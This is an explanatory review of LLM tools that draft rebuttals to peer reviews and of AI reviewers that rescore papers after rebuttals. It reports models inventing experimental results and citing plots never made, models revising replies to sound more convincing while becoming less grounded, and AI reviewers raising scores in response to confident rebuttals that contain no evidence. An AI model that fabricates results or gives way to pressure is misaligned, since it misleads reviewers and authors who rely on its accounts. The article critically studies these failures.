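Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average score of defence *i*, and *N* is the number of defences. The planner uses the best defence only if its probability is at least 0.8. If four out of five defences score 0, the fifth needs a score of about 2.8 to be used. About 62% of review points got a defence this way, and the system replied to the others without one.

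In one case, a reviewer objected that a method for hiding images inside other images recovered the hidden images much less accurately than a rival called HiNet. The proposed defences were that the accuracy measure was unsuitable, that the method beat HiNet in one setting, and that it worked well on a harder task. The planner found the strongest support for the last defence. A reviewer could look that claim up in the paper, so it may well be grounded. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because the method can do well on a harder task and still be much worse than HiNet at this one.

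DRPG has no option to admit that the reviewer is right. Han and colleagues left it out because LLMs "tend to admit weaknesses by default". They also forbade promises of new work, which could let the system avoid the question. The ban on promises usefully keeps uncheckable commitments out of the reply. But a rebuttal that never concedes anything can't help a reviewer tell the authors' strong points from their weak ones. In a test with DRPG running on Llama 3.3 70B, 66% of the chosen defences were clarifications, which tell reviewers that they have misunderstood something.

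### What 98% accuracy measures

Han and colleagues report that the planner identifies the best defence with 98.64% accuracy. To train and test it, they took rebuttals that had led reviewers to raise their scores, extracted the authors' defence for each point, and mixed it with five defences that an LLM had proposed. The planner was right if it picked the authors' defence, which a random guess would do 17% of the time.

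Telling the authors' defence from five written by an LLM is a narrower skill than knowing which argument is true or will persuade. The LLM hadn't read the paper, so the task is partly to spot the defence written by someone who knew it. Some of the clues can be found without the paper, since a version of the planner that never saw it still picked correctly 62% of the time.

In actual use, the LLM that hasn't read the paper writes all five candidate defences, so the planner has to choose the best of them rather than find a human one. Its accuracy at that task could be much lower than 98%, and if all five are bad, the only protection is the 0.8 threshold.

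The claim that these rebuttals had raised scores is based partly on estimates. Some of the original scores were missing from the dataset, so Han and colleagues had another LLM estimate them from the discussion and the final score.

### "Beyond the average human level"

Han and colleagues also say that DRPG performs "beyond the average human level" with an 8-billion-parameter model. They base this on two automatic comparisons with real rebuttals written by paper authors.

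In one test, GPT-4o compared pairs of rebuttals and preferred DRPG's 61% of the time. Its instructions were to ignore promises and planned revisions and to remember that the goal was to convince the reviewer, not to admit weakness. DRPG follows the same rules, but the human authors did not know about them. An author who accepted a criticism and promised to fix the problem would get no credit for doing so. GPT-4o also had to judge whether each rebuttal was consistent with the paper, but the only inputs named in its instructions are a review and two rebuttals.

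GPT-4o can reward a rebuttal for citing evidence that doesn't address the reviewer's complaint. In one case, a reviewer had complained that a dataset contained only 20 images, and two versions of the system both answered that 20 were enough to show the idea could work. GPT-4o's comment favored the full system's answer because it referred to specific tables, which GPT-4o counted as more evidence. Those tables report how well the method did on the small dataset, so they can't show that the dataset was large enough.

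The other comparison used a small model that Han and colleagues had trained to predict the score a reviewer would give after reading the rebuttal. It predicted an average of 5.78 out of 10 with DRPG's rebuttals and 5.72 with the real ones, a tiny difference. When DRPG ran on either of two larger models, Mixtral and Llama, its average was 5.68, below the human figure.

The predictor matched the real reviewer's score exactly in 71% of test cases. In the evaluation data, 1,347 of 2,097 reviews kept their original score, so if the 71% refers to all of those reviews, a program that always predicted no change would have been right 64% of the time.

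Han and colleagues had three computer scientists compare DRPG's rebuttals to 50 reviews with those from a version without the planner. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 78% of cases, which gives some support for using GPT-4o to compare two AI systems. This comparison didn't test whether people would prefer DRPG's rebuttals to those of real authors, who make different kinds of argument and can report new work.

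### The developers' defence

He and colleagues say they built RebuttalAgent to help "fresh scholars" with a difficult stage of publishing. Their abstract includes a disclaimer that the system's replies are for reference and do not replace the authors' own analysis. They acknowledge that the system may pick up "inappropriate and unscholarly persuasion strategies" from its training data. Han and colleagues argue that DRPG could save researchers time, but tell authors to verify its output because LLMs make things up.

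Helping newcomers with sound papers is a good reason to build such a tool. But neither system first checks whether the criticism is correct, so both offer the same help to an author whose theorem is false.

He and colleagues guard against fabrication mainly by removing comments that ask for new experiments. This precaution is sensible, but the canonical-space reply shows that it isn't enough. That reviewer asked about performance, and RebuttalAgent added the experiment unprompted. The precaution might even backfire, because removing these requests from the training data also removes the replies in which authors say, "We have not run this."

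The disclaimers leave the checking to the authors, which works if they have time and want to find errors. An author would immediately notice a placeholder like "Section X.Y", but would need to read more carefully to catch a plausible but wrong statement about their own algorithm, especially one that helps the paper.

### Later systems and general-purpose models

Kong and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2026, still count rebuttal among the less explored uses of AI in research. Some newer tools involve the author more. For example, *Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) presents a tool designed to work with a little guidance from the author.

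A more automated approach appeared in August. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained one model to review papers and another, InternAdvocate, to answer reviews. They deliberately kept LLM judges out of the reward. In a test on reviews, they had found that an LLM judge preferred their model to its base version 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time when they swapped the order of the two texts. (Han and colleagues randomised the order in their GPT-4o comparisons, which stops either system from benefiting consistently but doesn't make the individual verdicts reliable.)

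InternAdvocate's reward is the sum of four parts, which score similarity to the real authors' rebuttal, format and length, sensible use of a search tool, and citations. If the generated rebuttal cites even one paper that the search tool didn't return, the whole output receives a penalty.

LLMs do invent references, so this rule addresses a real problem and gives authors something they can check. But it only establishes that the cited paper exists and that the system found it. The paper may not support the sentence that cites it, and the rule doesn't cover claims about the authors' own work.

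InternAdvocate's instructions handle missing experiments better than RebuttalAgent's training does. The system must either argue that the experiment is unnecessary or acknowledge that nobody has run it, and must never invent results. But the instructions also ask it to list "any actions or changes made to the manuscript", although it cannot change the manuscript. The similarity reward may also discourage honesty, because it rewards InternAdvocate for sounding like real authors, who often report new results.

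Unlike the RebuttalAgent and DRPG teams, Su and colleagues asked people to compare generated rebuttals with real ones. Annotators preferred InternAdvocate's rebuttals in 80% of comparisons. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit a sample of 20 comparisons per system. If the sample was that small, the true rate could be quite different. The annotators chose the better text overall, with correctness as one of several criteria, and unlike reviewers, they had no score of their own to defend.

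InternAdvocate's base model did almost as well without rebuttal training, beating the human authors in 70% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 won 55%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more often than they won. Similarly, when He and colleagues prompted o3 to follow RebuttalAgent's steps, Rebuttal-RM scored it 9.34, only 0.08 below the specially trained system. Authors who want a persuasive rebuttal can therefore get most of the measured benefit from a general-purpose model and a good prompt.

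## Tests of whether generated rebuttals stay true to the paper

A persuasiveness score can't distinguish a true reply from a well-written false one, so some research groups have tried to measure truth separately, or at least agreement with the paper. Wu and colleagues include faithfulness in their definition of rebuttal generation, which is writing responses that "directly and faithfully address reviewer critiques". Measuring faithfulness first requires deciding what a reply should be faithful to.

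### Judges and reference texts

Three studies from early 2026 use different methods to test whether generated rebuttals stay true to the paper. In *Author-in-the-Loop Response Generation and Evaluation*, Ruan and Gurevych (2026) use GPT-5 to break each reply into atomic facts, which are statements that make a single claim. "Our model has 12 layers and trains in two hours" contains two such facts. GPT-5 then compares each fact with the material the writing model received, such as passages from the paper, and labels it supported, unsupported or contradicted.

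Khatri and Patwardhan compare generated rebuttals with the real authors' reply to the same criticism, which they assume is correct. Their judge can therefore recognise facts that only the authors knew. But if the authors misled the reviewer, a tool that repeats their claim still passes the test.

In *Paper2Rebuttal*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) rely mostly on an LLM's quality scores, but they also asked nine researchers to rate draft replies to reviews of their own papers. A paper's authors are probably the best judges available, because they know which experiments they ran.

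An unsupported statement can still be true. Ruan and Gurevych tested their method on 48 exchanges from EMNLP 2024, a language-processing conference, in which the reviewer said they had raised the score. In the real authors' replies, 46% of the facts had support, 45% had none, and 9% contradicted the reference text. Authors often tell reviewers things they haven't written down anywhere else, so a low support score can come from candour as well as invention.

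Automatic checkers also make mistakes. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into human-written reviews and found that existing detectors struggled to tell them from legitimate criticism. Checking a rebuttal likewise means matching a short claim to a long technical paper. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which covers papers written by AI research agents, reports no known study that had tested automatic checkers' verdicts claim by claim against labels from people who couldn't see those verdicts.

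### Error rates in direct drafts

The simplest way to generate a rebuttal is to give an LLM the paper and the review and ask for a reply. Khatri and Patwardhan did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the drafts scored 0.45 for factual correctness, meaning fewer than half of the passages passed.

Ruan and Gurevych gave five models only the review, not the paper. In the models' replies, 31–48% of the facts were supported and 9–13% contradicted the reference text. A model can hardly do well on this test without seeing the paper, but the instructions allowed a placeholder wherever the reply needed information from the author. Four of the models used one in 54–96% of their replies, and the fifth, Phi-4, never did.

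In Ma and colleagues' study, researchers rated direct drafts from 1 to 5 for "faithfulness and argumentation". Gemini 3 Flash's drafts scored 2.88 and GPT-5 mini's scored 2.30. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may misread papers less often, but they still won't have information about an experiment that the authors haven't mentioned.

### Paper2Rebuttal: collecting evidence before writing

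Ma and colleagues built their system to gather evidence before writing. It splits the reviews into single concerns and merges those that one answer would cover. Requests for two different baselines stay separate, since each needs its own experiment. The system then makes a second pass to find concerns it missed.

The system also condenses the paper into a summary and checks each part against the original to catch lost claims. For each concern, it replaces the relevant parts of the summary with the original passages, so the model that plans the answer receives the exact wording of those passages and an outline of everything else. He and colleagues' RebuttalAgent, by contrast, is given only a few retrieved paragraphs.

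Some concerns, such as a dispute over novelty, need evidence from other papers. The system searches the literature for this evidence and writes a brief on each useful paper, including what the authors can safely cite and where the comparison does not hold.

The system then writes a plan that the authors can inspect and edit. It answers the concerns it can from the paper. If a concern calls for a new experiment, the system is supposed to add the work to a to-do list rather than produce a result. After the authors approve the plan, an LLM drafts the letter and marks any missing result "[TBD]".

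Ma and colleagues tested the system on 106 exchanges about 20 papers from ICLR 2023. Gemini 3 Flash graded each reply from 0 to 5 on nine qualities, two of which appear below. The last column shows ratings from the nine researchers, who scored replies to 33 comments on their own submissions to CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Each cell gives the direct draft's score, then the full system's.

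| Model | Coverage of concerns | Evidence support | Authors' rating of faithfulness and argumentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.65 → 4.43 | 3.01 → 3.23 | not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.98 → 4.66 | 3.32 → 3.42 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.00 → 4.51 | 3.30 → 3.39 | 2.88 → 4.33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.61 → 4.34 | 2.92 → 3.31 | 2.30 → 3.97 |

The system clearly misses fewer concerns, but it is harder to tell from the automatic scores whether it is more truthful, because none of the nine measures faithfulness. The closest is "Evidence support", on which a rebuttal scores 5 for new quantitative results and 4 for numbers already in the paper. The judge's instructions don't mention checking against the paper's text, so an invented number could score higher than a real one.

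The authors' ratings are better evidence, and they rose by about 1.5 points. On the same 33 comments, the automatic score for argumentation rose by only 0.2 to 0.4, so the authors may have noticed errors that the LLM judge couldn't detect. But only nine authors gave ratings, and their rating combined faithfulness with the quality of the argument. They weren't told which system had written each draft, though to-do lists may have revealed this.

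### Where the safeguards leak

Leaving a blank for a missing result is a good idea, but the example in Ma and colleagues' instructions already states the conclusion: "Our method achieves an accuracy of [TBD] on ImageNet, outperforming the baseline." Authors whose experiment goes badly would have to notice that and rewrite the sentence.

One of the showcased replies goes further and cites results from plots that nobody had made. A reviewer thought that a proposition stated the opposite of what the paper claimed elsewhere. The system explained the apparent contradiction and added making scatter plots and calculating their correlations to its to-do list. The summary of the same reply then cites "empirical scatter plots showing strong positive correlation (r > 0.9)".

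The instructions may contribute to this. A line in capital letters forbids invented numbers, but a later line describes the reply's additional experimental data as "speculative" and calls for a text that nobody would immediately recognise as AI-written.

Prohibitions have failed elsewhere too. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that writes research papers and revises them after feedback. When addressing the feedback required experiments the system hadn't run, its writing agent tended to make up results, even when explicitly told not to. Supplying enough of the real results helped more than the instruction.

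Ma and colleagues also tested their safeguards with an ablation, in which they removed the checking steps to see what those steps contributed. Evidence support stayed at 3.39 and coverage rose from 4.51 to 4.54. They attribute the rise to padding, since an unchecked reply mentions more things. In their example, a reviewer doubted that Equation 4 matched the paper's claim to handle settings where the past matters as well as the present. The unchecked reply was a glossary, while the checked one promised to rewrite Equation 4 to include past actions.

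That promise is more specific, but it nearly concedes the reviewer's point. The reviewer would still need to know which version of the equation the experiments used.

### Defend and the value of knowing the answer

Khatri and Patwardhan compared four ways of writing a rebuttal:

- Direct generation takes the paper and the whole review and produces a reply in one step.
- Segment-wise generation answers each part of the review separately and joins the answers.
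- The sequential approach first predicts whether a criticism is flawed, what type of error it contains and how to respond, and then writes the reply.
- Defend adds the author, who sees a segment-wise draft first and can correct each prediction if the draft is wrong.

| Approach | Factual correctness | Consistency | Strength of refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Segment-wise | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
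| Sequential, predicted labels | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Defend, correct labels | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Strength of refutation measures whether a reply rejects a criticism where the real authors did. The rise from 0.29 to 0.76 is not clear evidence that involving authors helps, because no authors took part in this comparison. Khatri and Patwardhan simulated their involvement by giving the model the correct labels, and the labels for how to respond came from what the real authors had written. The model was therefore told that the authors had rejected a criticism before it wrote the reply, and the judge then checked whether the reply rejected it too.

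The result does show that the model could carry out a decision that it was poor at making itself. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, and is 1 for perfect predictions) was 0.53 for predicting whether a criticism was flawed and 0.16 for predicting the choice of response.

Even with correct labels, about a quarter of the passages fell short on factual correctness. Adding outside literature raised Defend's score from 0.74 to 0.77, while replacing the full paper with retrieved passages lowered it to 0.71. These differences are small, and the test covered only four papers with 185 review segments. Gemini 2.0 Flash both wrote and judged the replies.

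Six researchers later tried the interactive tool. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.92 for factual accuracy and 4.25 for saving effort.

### Who checks that a task is done?

The last step in Defend is to choose which of eleven actions the reply should take. These include rejecting a criticism, conceding it, promising a change for the camera-ready version, and stating that "the task has already been done". In that last case, the reply should also "pinpoint where".

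Asking for a location is sensible because it gives the reviewer something to look up. But Khatri and Patwardhan describe no step in which the tool confirms that the location exists or contains the change. If the authors did the work after submitting, the paper has no such location, and an LLM told to name one may make it up. The tool can also suggest this action, using the same predictions that scored 0.16, and a tired author may accept the suggestion without checking it.

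The label comes from DISAPERE, where it described what authors wrote. Kennard and colleagues found that authors sometimes treated a plain criticism as a request and replied that they had dealt with it. Ruan and Gurevych more accurately define the label as a "claim that a requested task has been completed". Labeling existing text this way requires no proof that the work happened, but in a writing tool the label becomes an instruction to claim that it did.

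In their instructions for conference rebuttals, Ruan and Gurevych let the model outline planned changes but tell it not to mention completed ones. This prevents some false claims of finished work, but it also stops authors from mentioning changes they have actually made.

### What author input changed

Ruan and Gurevych studied what happens when authors tell the model what they know. They simulated the authors' input with sentences added or changed in the final paper, matched to the review comments that these edits addressed.

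With the edits alone, the share of supported facts rose from 31–48% to 58–77%. Adding the surrounding paragraphs and five passages from the submitted paper raised it to 71–78%, and contradictions fell to 3–6%. GPT-5 also rated the replies more specific and convincing. Part of the rise in support may be automatic, because the checker compares each reply with everything the model received, and a longer reference text can support more claims. The edits also date from after the decision, when the authors knew how their revisions had turned out, so real notes written during a ten-day response period would be rougher.

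Giving a model some of the information it needs may also make it less likely to flag what is missing. With the fullest input, 17–24% of facts still had no support, but the models had mostly stopped leaving placeholders for the author to fill in, using them in at most 15% of replies.

The most worrying result comes from a later step, in which each model revised its reply using GPT-5's feedback. The feedback included the share of facts with support, and the instructions asked for better factuality as well as a more convincing reply. Every model's reply became more convincing and less grounded:

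| Model | Facts with support | Convincingness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 67.3% → 48.9% | 0.613 → 0.725 |
| Qwen3 | 72.4% → 57.6% | 0.700 → 0.758 |
| Llama 3.3 | 78.8% → 65.7% | 0.504 → 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% → 72.8% | 0.625 → 0.704 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% → 71.5% | 0.621 → 0.675 |

These figures are for replies with a length limit. Without one, all five models moved in the same directions.

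The feedback may explain the drop in supported claims. In a published example, GPT-5 advises adding statistics, evaluation results or ablations, with references to figures and tables. An author could find these, but a model that doesn't have them can either ignore the advice or write something that sounds like them. Contradictions hardly changed, so the drop in supported claims was mostly matched by a rise in claims that the material neither supports nor contradicts. Some of those may be true, but a reviewer would have trouble finding out which.

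### One missing ablation, four replies

Reviewers often ask for ablations. *AblationBench* (2025) started from about 22,800 ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025 and found 5,960 whose reviewers had suggested a missing ablation.

Suppose a paper introduces a translation model with a "memory module", and a reviewer writes that no ablation shows whether the module helps. The authors could reply with any of the four kinds of claim:

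- **Grounded:** "Table 5 reports the model without the memory module. Accuracy falls from 84.0 to 81.2."
- **Unverifiable:** "We have now run this ablation. Accuracy falls by 2.8 points without the module."
- **Commitment:** "We will add this ablation to the camera-ready version."
- **About the reviewer:** "The reviewer has misread Section 3. The module cannot be removed, because the decoder needs its output."

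A grounding check that compares each reply with the submitted paper would give these results:

| Reply | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| Table 5 has the ablation | supported | caught, because the table is missing or differs |
| New ablation result | unsupported | unsupported |
| Promise to add it | nothing to compare | nothing to compare |
| Reviewer misread Section 3 | supported | caught if Section 3 describes the module as optional |

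The check works on replies that point to the paper, provided that it covers what each number refers to. A reply might give 81.2 as the score for a model without one component, when Table 5 reports that score for a model without a different component. Searching for "81.2" would miss this error. *Beyond fabrication* calls it misattribution, where a real number appears under the wrong experiment, metric or run.

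A supported claim may also fail to answer the criticism. Even if the decoder needs the module's output, the authors could replace the module with something simpler and measure the difference.

The check returns the same verdict on the new result whether the authors ran the experiment or made it up. In Ruan and Gurevych's sample, more than half of honest authors' facts lacked support, so rejecting every unsupported claim would punish them. The verdict is more useful for showing reviewers which claims need evidence from another source.

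The writing tools don't solve this either. Paper2Rebuttal would put the ablation on the to-do list and leave a blank for the result, and Defend would let the author choose whether to say the task is done. If an author types "2.8" into the blank without running the ablation, the finished reply looks the same as an honest one. It would also score well under Ma and colleagues' scoring guide, which for evidence gives 5 to new numbers, a basic score of 4 to the pointer to Table 5, and 2 to the promise.

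### What a faithful reply can leave out

Suppose Table 5 covers two datasets, and removing the module improves accuracy on the second. A reply that cites only the first dataset passes the check because each of its facts is in the paper, but it misleads the reviewer about whether the module helps.

To catch this, a check would have to find every result in the paper that bears on the criticism and see which ones the reply omits. Ruan and Gurevych's measure also looks for omissions, but only of facts in the authors' own edits. When the models received only those edits, their replies included 51–70% of the facts in them. When the models also received the surrounding text and passages from the paper, their replies included 36–50%, even though the share of supported facts held steady or rose. Models therefore leave out a lot even when the missing facts would help the authors. None of the three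 studies measures how often models leave out results that would hurt the authors' case.

Checking a new result in a rebuttal requires records from outside the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit that looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-produced research. With only the manuscript, the audit was right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right about half the time. With records of how the AI systems had done the work, its accuracy rose to 81.5%. Reviewers reading a rebuttal usually don't have these records.

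## Experiments on AI reviewers that receive rebuttals

Some AI reviewers read the authors' rebuttal and then score the paper again. They have to check the rebuttal against the paper and decide how much it should change the score. The most direct test so far used rebuttals that should not have changed the score.

### Rebuttals without evidence

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025: 25 rejected and 25 from each grade of acceptance (poster, spotlight and oral presentation). They removed details that could identify the authors, then had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review each paper and score it from 0 to 10. A program answered each review with a confident rebuttal that offered no evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, this tactic generally starts by claiming that the reviewer misunderstood the work, then questions the reviewer's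 expertise.

Gemini 2.5 raised its scores by 0.42 points on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT 5.1 by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71), and no score fell. The paper's text gives 81% as the share of papers that gained, while a figure caption gives 89% of cases. Both could be right if 81 papers gained with both models and most of the others gained with one, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are far above the 29.7% of reviews whose scores changed after a rebuttal in *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026).

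Chance is an unlikely explanation. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) had AI reviewers review the same papers repeatedly, and their scores for a paper typically varied by 0.10 to 0.28 points. Such random variation would have lowered some scores.

### The missing comparisons

Wang and colleagues call the result a "near-universal capitulation", but their design can't distinguish capitulation from ordinary revision. They compared each new score only with the model's first score, and they never gave a model a sound rebuttal or a request to reconsider that contained no argument.

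Without a control that only asks the model to reconsider, nobody can say how much of the rise in score came from the rebuttal. A model might raise its score whenever it is asked to look again, perhaps because it treats a follow-up message as a hint that its first answer was too harsh. Some of the criticisms were presumably also wrong. A model told that it has misread a paper may find the passage and correctly drop the complaint, even though the rebuttal gave no evidence.

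Without the sound rebuttal, nobody can say whether the models respond more to evidence than to confidence. These invented numbers show three kinds of reviewer that would all produce a rise of half a point in this experiment:

| Message after the first review | Gives way to confidence | Drifts up on any second look | Weighs evidence, imperfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to reconsider | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
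| Evidence-free rebuttal | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sound rebuttal | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

Wang and colleagues measured only the case in the middle row. A conference could still learn a lot from the third reviewer's scores, but it would learn nothing about the quality of a rebuttal from the first two reviewers' scores.

Two other results from the same study give weak evidence about why the scores rose. Rejected papers gained as much as papers accepted as oral presentations. If the models had been correctly withdrawing mistaken criticisms, the better papers should probably have gained more. Wang and colleagues also rewrote the papers' main claims in bolder language, which slightly lowered scores, by 0.10 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.24 with GPT 5.1. Bold wording alone therefore doesn't seem to raise these models' scores. The rise more likely came from contradicting the models or asking them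 twice.

### Tests with a right answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell whether an LLM was right to change its response. In SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, an LLM answers a question in mathematics or medicine and then faces a challenge. *FIGS* (2026) describes four levels of challenge, each adding to the one before: a plain contradiction, a claim to expertise, a justification and an invented citation.

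Wang and colleagues cite SycEval's finding that models changed their answers in this way in 58% of cases. That figure includes changes from wrong to right. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15% of cases, so roughly three quarters of the changes were improvements. *FIGS* objects that one label covers both giving way to pressure and accepting a valid correction.

The improvements don't prove good judgment either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the test, explains that challenges pushing towards the correct answer also come with invented support, so a model that accepts one can be right for a bad reason.

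The details of such a test can also affect its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that SycEval's results depended partly on whether the challenge named the answer it wanted and on where in the message a formatting instruction appeared, though the models still gave in to challenges of every strength. Wang and colleagues' finding that scores rise may also hold when the rebuttals are written differently, but the size of the rise could change considerably.

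### Rebuttals that make an argument

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) used 1,963 papers from ICLR 2025 to test how AI reviewers respond to fuller rebuttals. An LLM read each paper, its reviews and a summary of related research, then wrote a single rebuttal to the most serious criticisms. The rebuttal had to cite the reviewers' claims or the literature, and could offer revisions such as an added ablation. The AI reviewers then had one chance to respond.

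Their verdicts agreed less well with the conference's real decisions after the rebuttal than before it. Sahu and colleagues gave the reviewers different personas, and the F1 score fell for all three of those they tested this way:

| Persona | F1 before rebuttal | F1 after rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Pedagogical (stresses clarity) | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Empiricist | 70.7 | 60.4 |

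The reviewers accepted more of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected fewer of those it had accepted. Sahu and colleagues suspect that this greater leniency comes from sycophancy. The published error rates are too high to be consistent with these F1 scores, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

This is better evidence of harm than a rise in scores, because it shows the AI reviewers moving away from human decisions. But the experiment also has no control in which the reviewers are only asked to reconsider, and ICLR's decisions are an imperfect measure of quality. An LLM wrote the rebuttals, and it couldn't run the experiments a real author might have reported.

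By contrast, AgentReview, a 2024 simulation of peer review, found that rebuttals play a limited role. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) leaves them out of its simulation for that reason. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds on AgentReview and keeps the rebuttal stage, but it bases acceptance on the average score across all stages, so a rise after the rebuttal counts for less because the lower first scores are still included.

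### Can newer models spot an incomplete answer?

Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 date from 2025. Rebuttal Bench tests later models on a narrower question, whether a claim in a rebuttal resolves the weakness the reviewer raised. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build the test from public exchanges at ICLR and in the journals *Nature Communications* and *eLife*, and from datasets including DISAPERE.

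Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100 on a version that the agent built after one sentence of human direction. On a harder version, built with detailed directions and chosen source material, it scored 65.9 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 43.5. Muse Spark's score understates its ability, because the procedure kept whichever valid version Muse Spark did worst on. Claude Opus 5's score is fairer because its results didn't affect that choice, but each version has only ten tasks.

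One draft of the benchmark was flawed because the files given to the models included notes stating that a table lacked a comparison the reviewer had requested. With those notes, the models scored close to the maximum. They could apparently recognise an inadequate reply once told about the gap, so noticing the gap may be the harder part.

### Scores that respond weakly to evidence

A rebuttal also gives an AI reviewer more favourable text about the paper, which can raise its score even when nobody challenges its review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM 60 ICLR 2026 papers with AI reviews and had it rewrite the papers without running new experiments, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of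 1 to 10.

The rise is close to the one Wang and colleagues found, but it wasn't due to style alone. Most of the edits changed wording, but some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, and one of the four sets of instructions told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* changed only the presentation, not the scientific content, and still raised scores by 1.21 points. Clearer writing can deserve a better score, but the AI reviewers also described the science as stronger, often by repeating the paper's praise of its own work.

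In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the evidence gets worse. They planted wrong numbers in 60 recent papers and had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 review them. Each wrong number contradicted something elsewhere in the same paper, so a careful reader could catch it. When a paper had five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one. About one in ten reviews of the unaltered paper mentioned the same values by coincidence.

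The scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, this drop is smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. Even removing the experiments section and every table lowered a paper's score by only about 6 points with Opus and 2.5 with Sonnet, and did not lower it with Haiku.

Nguyen and Bagci had planned to test formally whether wrong numbers lower a paper's score as much as missing ones do. They judged the test inconclusive under their own rules because the control failed: removing all the evidence never lowered the score by the required minimum of 10 points. If deleting the results hardly changes a score, the score is a poor way to tell whether a rebuttal supplied any.

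This suggests that a conference should read an AI reviewer's comments on a rebuttal before looking at the new score. The comments may well mention that a number in the rebuttal conflicts with the paper, even if the score goes up.

### What half a point can do

Even half a point on a ten-point scale could matter for a paper near the line between acceptance and rejection. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) models ICLR decisions from 2024 and 2025. In that model, each extra point in a paper's average score adds 3.327 to the log odds of acceptance.

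If a paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and every reviewer raises their score by half a point, the odds of acceptance grow by a factor of e<sup>3.327 × 0.5</sup>, or about 5.3, and the chance becomes 84%. If only one reviewer in four does so, the average score rises by 0.125 and the chance becomes about 60%.

These figures describe how real committees treated papers with different scores. They don't show what effect inflating a score would have, since an area chair who read the empty rebuttal might ignore the increase. If a fixed cut-off replaced human judgment, a half-point increase would change the decision for every paper less than half a point below the cut-off.

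AI reviewers also use less of the scale than people do. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR papers, it scored nearly all of them between 6 and 7, regardless of quality, so a half-point change covers half of that range.

### AI-written meta-reviews

A persuasive rebuttal can also reach an LLM if the area chair uses one to help write the meta-review. Sharma and colleagues estimate from wording patterns that about 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews show significant LLM involvement. Chairs whose meta-reviews showed these signs were slightly more likely than other chairs to accept papers with the same scores. The difference would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%, but it may reflect which chairs use LLMs rather than an effect of the LLMs themselves.

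Meta-reviews written entirely by GPT-4o were much harsher. They recommended accepting 19% of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 47%. GPT-4o received the reviews and the scoring scales but no rebuttals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rebuttal would have swayed it. It does show that an LLM that is lenient as a reviewer is not necessarily lenient in other roles.

Sahu and colleagues' AI meta-reviewer reads the rebuttal. It also checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and the literature, and discards those without support. This fact-checking can protect authors from a mistaken review, but it doesn't cover their replies, so a false rebuttal gets less scrutiny than a false criticism.

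### Where an AI score counts

Most official trials have used AI reviews as advice. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest, which was run by AAAI, a large general AI conference. In 2025, each of the 22,977 papers in full review for the 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review. Authors whose papers reached the second phase could respond to this review, but it gave no score or recommendation, so a persuasive response could not raise an AI score.

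Senior committee members could still use the AI reviews when deciding which papers went on to the second phase. In a survey, 13.8% of committee respondents agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

AI scores did affect selection at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers by AI systems. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that three LLMs scored the submissions and that papers averaging 4.0 or more advanced to the next stage. The organisers then made the final selection using both AI and human reviews. A paper averaging 3.9 would have advanced if one of the three LLMs had scored it 0.3 points higher. The difference between models was much larger than that, with GPT-5 giving an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving 4.23.

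| Venue | What the AI supplied | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agents4Science 2025 | Reviews with scores | Average score decided who advanced; people made the final choices |
| AAAI-26 | One review per paper, no score | Advice to the committee |
| NeurIPS 2026 experiment | Help for some human reviewers, assigned at random | Indirect at most, through the human reviewer |
| EMNLP 2026 experiment | Reviews shown to authors after the rebuttal period | None |

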